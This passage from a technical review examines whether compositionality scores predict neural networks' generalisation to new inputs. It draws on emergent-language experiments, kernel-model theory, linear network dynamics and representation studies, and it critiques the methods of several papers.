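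The scores were better at predicting how easily a new network could learn the language. Chaabouni and colleagues kept the Senders from successful pairs and trained new Receivers with them. For Receivers of the original design, the positional score correlated with learning speed at 0.87 and with accuracy on new objects at 0.80. For feedforward Receivers, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.50.

### Parts that suit the task

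In *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, Kharitonov and Baroni (2020) replaced the Sender with a fixed code, which let them choose the language. Each input had two attributes, i₁ and i₂, with 31 values each. The first code sent one attribute per symbol. The second sent their difference and their sum:

$$m_1=i_1-i_2,\qquad m_2=i_1+i_2\pmod{31}$$

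No single symbol of the second code carries information about either attribute, so the code's positional score is 0. The table gives the accuracy of one type of Receiver on new combinations.

| The Receiver must output | One attribute per symbol | Difference and sum |
|---|---|---|
| The two attributes | 97% | 8% |
| Their difference and sum | 6% | 97% |
| Two other combinations of the attributes | 0% | 0% |

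Which code was better depended entirely on the task, and so did learning speed. Compositionality may still be useful, because the second code is compositional if the parts are the difference and the sum, which the second task needs. Similarly, a network that stores 4 in place of 1 and 3 would get a poor score if the experimenter listed only digits as parts, even though the division requires 4.

Perkins (2021), in *Neural Networks Can Understand Compositional Functions That Humans Do Not*, argues that the usual scores measure the kinds of structure that people recognise. Perkins disguised a language that joins one word per attribute by applying the same random linear transformation to every message. The disguised language scored as non-compositional, and people got only 4% of held-out examples right. Yet standard networks learned to produce it in about twice the time they needed for the original,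 compared with more than 20 times for a language of random messages. This could explain why scores and generalisation do not always match, although learning times alone do not show how well the networks would handle held-out combinations.

More general scores do not have a much better record of predicting generalisation. According to *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages* (2022), Andreas, who devised tree reconstruction error, also reported runs in which low-scoring languages generalised well. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) cites Andreas's work as evidence that compositionality and generalisation are only weakly correlated. The complexity-based ratio was higher for languages that had passed through several generations of networks, but this links the ratio to a training method, not to accuracy on new inputs.

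### When internal signals and answers disagree

*Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) compared the vectors of 12 language models with the models' answers to three kinds of question. The first asked whether a sentence still implies the same things after an adjective is added. A new record is a record, but an alleged thief may not be a thief. The second asked whether an adjective carries over to a broader category. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal. The third asked models to recognise that a trench coat is a coat and a turncoat is not.

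Larger models and models trained to follow instructions often did worse. On the first task, LLaMA-2 7B's score fell from 78 to 18 after instruction tuning. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder scored 78, while the 14-billion-parameter version scored 13. Yet linear probes on the first two tasks and comparisons of word vectors on the third stayed above chance in all the models. Dhar and colleagues concluded that the models reliably develop compositional representations but do not consistently use them to answer correctly.

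Part of this gap may have a simpler explanation. The scores are weighted F1 scores, which combine a separate score for each possible answer. On the second task, five of the 12 models scored exactly 33.33, the score a model gets by always giving the same answer on a balanced yes-or-no test. On the first task, three models scored exactly 78.49, which a constant answer would produce if it were right for about 85% of the questions. The fall from 78 to 18 may therefore reflect a change in the model's default answer more than a loss of ability.

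The probes also had the advantage of learning from labelled examples, while the models had only a prompt. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the models use the information that the probes found. Vegner and colleagues' 2025 survey distinguishes systematic behaviour from systematic representations because a model can represent information without using it. The survey gives a clearer example of this, a transformer that failed to use variables present in its activations.

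### Evidence that compositional structure helps

An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, found a closer link between the score and success on new inputs. They trained small transformers on commands such as "jump twice then look" and measured how well a fitted function could predict the vector for a phrase from the vectors for its parts. They call the average prediction error "homomorphism error". The training commands contained at most two actions and the test commands contained five to twelve, so the experiment mainly tested whether the models could handle longer commands.

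When An and Du inserted up to 15 meaningless words into the training commands, the error for phrases such as "jump twice" rose about sixfold, and test accuracy fell from about 47% to 42%. A curve fitted to the results accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. But the meaningless words could have caused both changes separately, and accuracy varied by only about five percentage points.

An and Du's second experiment is more informative because it changed the error directly. They added a penalty for homomorphism error during training, and accuracy improved significantly (p = 0.023). But they defined the vector for "jump twice" as the average of the vectors for "jump" and "twice", and the fitted function used in training received both of those vectors. The function could therefore reach zero error by averaging them, regardless of how the transformer processed the phrase. The result shows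 that the penalty helped, but not that it helped by making the transformer more compositional.

In larger models tested on images, Uselis and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 27% to 95% on unseen combinations of visual concepts. The models that generalised well had nearly additive representations, with different kinds of concept in perpendicular directions. The researchers also showed that with this structure, two combinations per concept value are enough for perfect generalisation.

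*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) goes further and proves that, under certain requirements, a model can generalise only if it has this structure. One requirement is stability across every valid choice of training combinations, so a model that only has to do well on average might generalise without this structure. In current vision models, which have the structure only partly, a closer fit went with higher accuracy on unseen combinations. This is the kind of evidence needed to show that a score is predictive, but the score measured additive structure and the task was to recognise concepts side by side, whereas in division the correct answer is not additive.

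### What a model with compositional inputs can generalise

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, worked out which new combinations kernel models, a simple kind of model, can handle. In a kernel model, the vectors for the inputs stay fixed, and training adjusts only the weights that turn those vectors into an answer. Some very wide networks behave almost this way. Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity between two vectors depends only on how many parts the inputs share, so a red circle is as similar to a red square as to a blue circle.

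They proved that such a model can only add up one contribution for each part and each combination of parts that it saw in training. With two parts, its response to a training input is

$$f(z_1,z_2)=f_1(z_1)+f_2(z_2)+f_{12}(z_1,z_2)$$

The last term lets the model memorise any answer. For a new pair, that term is missing, so the response is additively separable.

Suppose the parts are a dividend and a divisor, and training includes every number but leaves out 2/1, 2/2, 4/1 and 4/2. Changing the divisor from 1 to 2 must then change the model's answers by the same amount for both dividends. But the correct answer falls by 1 when the dividend is 2 and by 2 when it is 4, so the model must get at least one of the four wrong.

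The outcome changes if the parts are the three digits of (a+b)/c. Suppose (1+3)/4 is new, but training included 1 as the first addend with the divisor 4, and 3 as the second addend with the same divisor. The model can use one contribution for each of these pairs:

$$\frac{1}{4}+\frac{3}{4}=1$$

The model can generalise to new pairs of addends without ever computing 1+3, so its score for separability through the sum could be poor even though it is accurate on this kind of new input. The method would not work if 3 had never occurred with the divisor 4.

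The model cannot generalise some relations at all. If it learns that A and B belong to the same group and that B and C do too, it cannot reliably infer that A and C do, because whether two items match cannot be calculated by adding a separate contribution from each.

### How memorisation leaks into new answers

Even when a task is additive, the kernel model may learn it only partly. For example, suppose the task is to add two numbers from −4 to 4, and the model is trained only on pairs that include 0. The training set includes 3+0 and 0+4 but not 3+4. Suppose also that 40% of the strength of the model's representation encodes the first number, 40% the second, and 20% the specific pair.

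Gradient descent finds the smallest weights that fit the training data. To output 3 for 3+0, it splits the 3 between the representations of the number and the pair in proportion to their strengths, 40 and 20, so the number contributes 2 and the pair contributes 1. In the same way, the 4 in 0+4 contributes about 2.67. The model has learned no contribution for the pair 3+4, so it adds only the 2 and the 2.67 and outputs about 4.67 instead of 7.

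Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. In general, the model multiplies the correct answer to a new sum by

$$m=\frac{pS}{1+(p-2)S}$$

where S is the strength of each number's own representation and p is how many numbers the training set combines with every other number. In the example, S is 0.4, p is 1 and m is 2/3. If training also included every pair with −1 or 1, p would be 3 and the answer to 3+4 would rise to 6. The model would be perfect on its training data in both cases.

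The same pattern appeared in image networks trained to add values assigned to pictures. Their answers to new pairs were too close to zero but still rose almost linearly with the correct answers. More varied training data reduced the error, as the formula predicts. In convolutional networks, placing two digits further apart in the image also reduced the error, and it made the vectors depend less on the specific pair.

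A second problem arises when training offers a shortcut. In one task, a context signal determined which of two features gave the correct category. In the hardest version, a model could classify two thirds of the training examples correctly from the context alone. Many kernel models relied on it, memorised the remaining examples and got every new combination wrong. The image networks also scored below chance on that version. The inputs to all these models kept the parts distinct, so a good compositionality score for the early vectors would not have predicted the failure.

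The theory does not cover networks that substantially change their representations during training. For instance, the transformers that learned to combine facts after long training came to represent intermediate answers that were not in their inputs.

### Why a shared layer mixes parts and wholes

Jarvis and colleagues studied networks whose hidden layer changes during training, but kept them linear so they could calculate the course of training exactly. Each item in their data has several two-valued features, such as large or small, and an identity input that is on only for that item. The network has to output some of the features and a label unique to each item. It could learn to produce the features from the feature inputs alone, or learn them item by item from the identity inputs.

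The network needs fewer examples to learn the features separately than to learn the labels. With three features there are eight items, and three suitable examples are enough to learn the mapping between features. Three randomly chosen items are suitable 57% of the time, and four contain a suitable set 91% of the time. To learn the labels, the network has to see all eight items.

Training does not separate the two problems. It strengthens patterns that connect inputs to outputs, and the strength of each pattern follows

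$$\pi(t)=\frac{\lambda/\delta}{1-\left(1-\frac{\lambda}{\delta\pi_0}\right)e^{-2\lambda t/\tau}}$$

Here π₀ is the starting strength, λ measures how strongly the pattern's input and output sides go together in the data, δ measures how much the input side varies, and τ sets the time scale. The strength rises along an S-shaped curve to λ/δ. The feature "large" always occurs with the identity of one of the large items, so the feature and these identities belong to the same pattern. As the network learns to use the feature, it also learns to use the identities.

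In one example, the identity inputs appear three times. Solving for the fully trained network shows that 8/11 of each feature output comes from the feature and 3/11 from the item's identity. A new item has no trained identity weights, so its feature outputs lose the 3/11. This is close to the memorisation leak. One reason ordinary training can leave a network between the compositional and holistic extremes is that both sources reduce the error, and nothing in the training procedure favours using only one.

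Giving the features and the labels separate hidden layers did not make the network fully systematic, because the feature layer could still use the identities. It became so only when the researchers separated the inputs as well. They could do this because they knew which inputs were compositional. A network trained on raw text or images would have to discover that.

They also tested a nonlinear network on pictures of three handwritten digits. It had to name each digit and give one of 1,000 labels to the whole number. When the tasks shared layers, the network generalised poorly even on individual digits. When each task had its own half of the filters, it generalised almost perfectly on naming the digits.

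### Two networks that draw the same skull

A network can also answer every possible input correctly and still have an internal structure that makes it hard to adapt. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose that ordinary training tends to produce what they call fractured entangled representations. A representation is fractured if the network uses several separate mechanisms where one could do the job, such as one for adding pencils and another for adding chickens. It is entangled if mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other.

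Kumar and colleagues' main example is the skull from the picture-breeding website Picbreeder, which Do and colleagues also used. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network with the same layers as the original, starting from random weights and using gradient descent until it drew an effectively identical skull. Because the only inputs are pixel coordinates, they could also display each neuron's activity as a picture.

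In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and some neurons correspond to features such as the eyes or mouth. In the trained network, the picture becomes symmetrical only in the output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network alters the height of the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. Changing any one weight in the trained network distorts the picture, usually breaking its symmetry.

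Examining individual neurons could miss a feature such as "mouth height" if a trained network stores it along a direction that involves many neurons, as the networks that represent numbers on circles do. Kumar and colleagues addressed this objection by examining the main directions of variation in the activity and by changing weights along random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, while the Picbreeder network still changed in meaningful ways. This makes a simple rotation an unlikely explanation for the disorder, but it does not rule out a more complicated code.

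The comparison also does not directly test generalisation, because both networks produce the right colour for every pixel and there are no held-out inputs. Changing the weights tests how easily the networks can be modified, which is a different property. The networks also have very different histories. The Picbreeder network descended from simpler networks that already drew symmetrical shapes, and people chose which pictures to breed at every step. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same evolutionary algorithm produced larger and apparently messier networks when given a fixed target picture. The cause of the difference may therefore be training towards one fixed target rather than gradient descent itself.

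Kumar and colleagues treat a whole picture as an analogy for everything a language model can do, but their evidence from language models is much weaker. GPT-3 correctly added up quantities of pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but got the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues note that larger models may have one shared method, or their separate methods may now cover more cases.

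### Training for factored representations

Later work suggests that gradient descent can produce more orderly networks. Do and colleagues found reusable structure in some carefully pruned networks, and Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried to encourage such structure during training. They added a second network, a "unified factored organizer", which compresses the main network's activity into very few numbers and tries to reconstruct the activity from them. Training penalizes the main network when the reconstruction is poor. The second network learns only from the activity it already reconstructs best, to keep it from adapting to irregular patterns.

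On a butterfly image from Picbreeder, the best networks had more symmetrical neurons and captured the main shape more clearly than networks trained the ordinary way. But the results varied with the random starting weights, the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately, and the comparison was visual.

The second experiment used division modulo 97, in which every result is a whole number from 0 to 96. For example, 3/2 is 50, because 2 × 50 = 100, which is 3 more than 97. A small transformer trained on half of the 9,312 problems took a median of 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on the other half. With the best version of the penalty, which applied to attention weights, it took 8,000. Both transformers were trained with weight decay, the usual method of keeping weights small. Without weight decay, training took 1,255,000 steps without the penalty and 11,000 with it,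 though two of the eight runs with the penalty did not succeed within the time allowed.

This is good evidence that pressure towards regular activity can speed up generalisation, but weaker evidence that factored representations are the reason. In some versions, a compressing network with fixed random weights also made training two to three times faster, so part of the benefit may come from restricting the activity to fewer dimensions. The ordinary transformer also eventually reached 99%, so the experiment tests how soon a network generalises, not which trained networks will.

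### What a score needs before it supports a prediction

Suppose a network has a low unexplained share for (a+b)/c, measured through the sum. Predicting its accuracy on new expressions would require knowing that those expressions need the sum. Kharitonov and Baroni's codes failed almost completely when the task required different parts. The prediction would also require the network's accuracy on each step, which the share does not measure.

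The training data matter as much as the score for predicting success on new inputs. We would need to know which digits, sums and divisors occurred together in training, and in which positions. For a large language model, tests on deliberately unusual combinations can only partly replace that information.

The score should also come with an intervention, such as swapping the sum on held-out problems, to check whether the later layers use the structure the score detected.

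Finally, the score needs to have been checked against accuracy in comparable networks. The check should use many separately trained networks that differ in accuracy, and test them on the same kind of new input as the prediction covers. It should also test whether adding the score to simpler predictors, such as accuracy on familiar inputs or the variety of the training data, improves the prediction. In Chaabouni and colleagues' game, the number of possible objects predicted generalisation far better than any of the three compositionality scores did.
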